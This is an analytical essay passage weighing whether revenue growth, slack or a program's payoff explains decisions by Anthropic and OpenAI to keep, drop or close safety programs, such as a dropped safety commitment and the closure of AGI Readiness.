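Revenue at both companies has risen in every year on record, so any recent decision coincided with record revenue. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the company's binding safety commitment with its valuation. Anthropic had the commitment when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. The pattern is suggestive, and a company with more to lose has more reason to drop a promise to stop. But Anthropic also started its model welfare program at a time of record revenue, so a list of dates and valuations would make growth look like the cause of either decision.

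Sometimes a safety program affects revenue. Part of OpenAI's revenue, for example, exists because its human feedback research survived. Better models can also increase both sales and safety testing, because they attract more customers and can do more dangerous things, which leads companies and governments to demand more testing. Testing would then grow along with sales even if executives never considered revenue when setting safety budgets.

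Total revenue also can't explain why OpenAI closed AGI Readiness but kept Preparedness in the same year. The payoff explanation can, because it is based on what each program contributes, and this is the main reason it has done better than the slack and crowding-out explanations.

A fall in revenue would be more informative than several more years of growth. If Anthropic cut its welfare research and basic interpretability work after a bad year and rebuilt them once sales recovered, slack would deserve much more weight as an explanation. Cuts during a boom, when chips were sold out, would suggest that commercial work had crowded the programs out, but only if someone also published the programs' share of compute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet reported a year in which its revenue fell.
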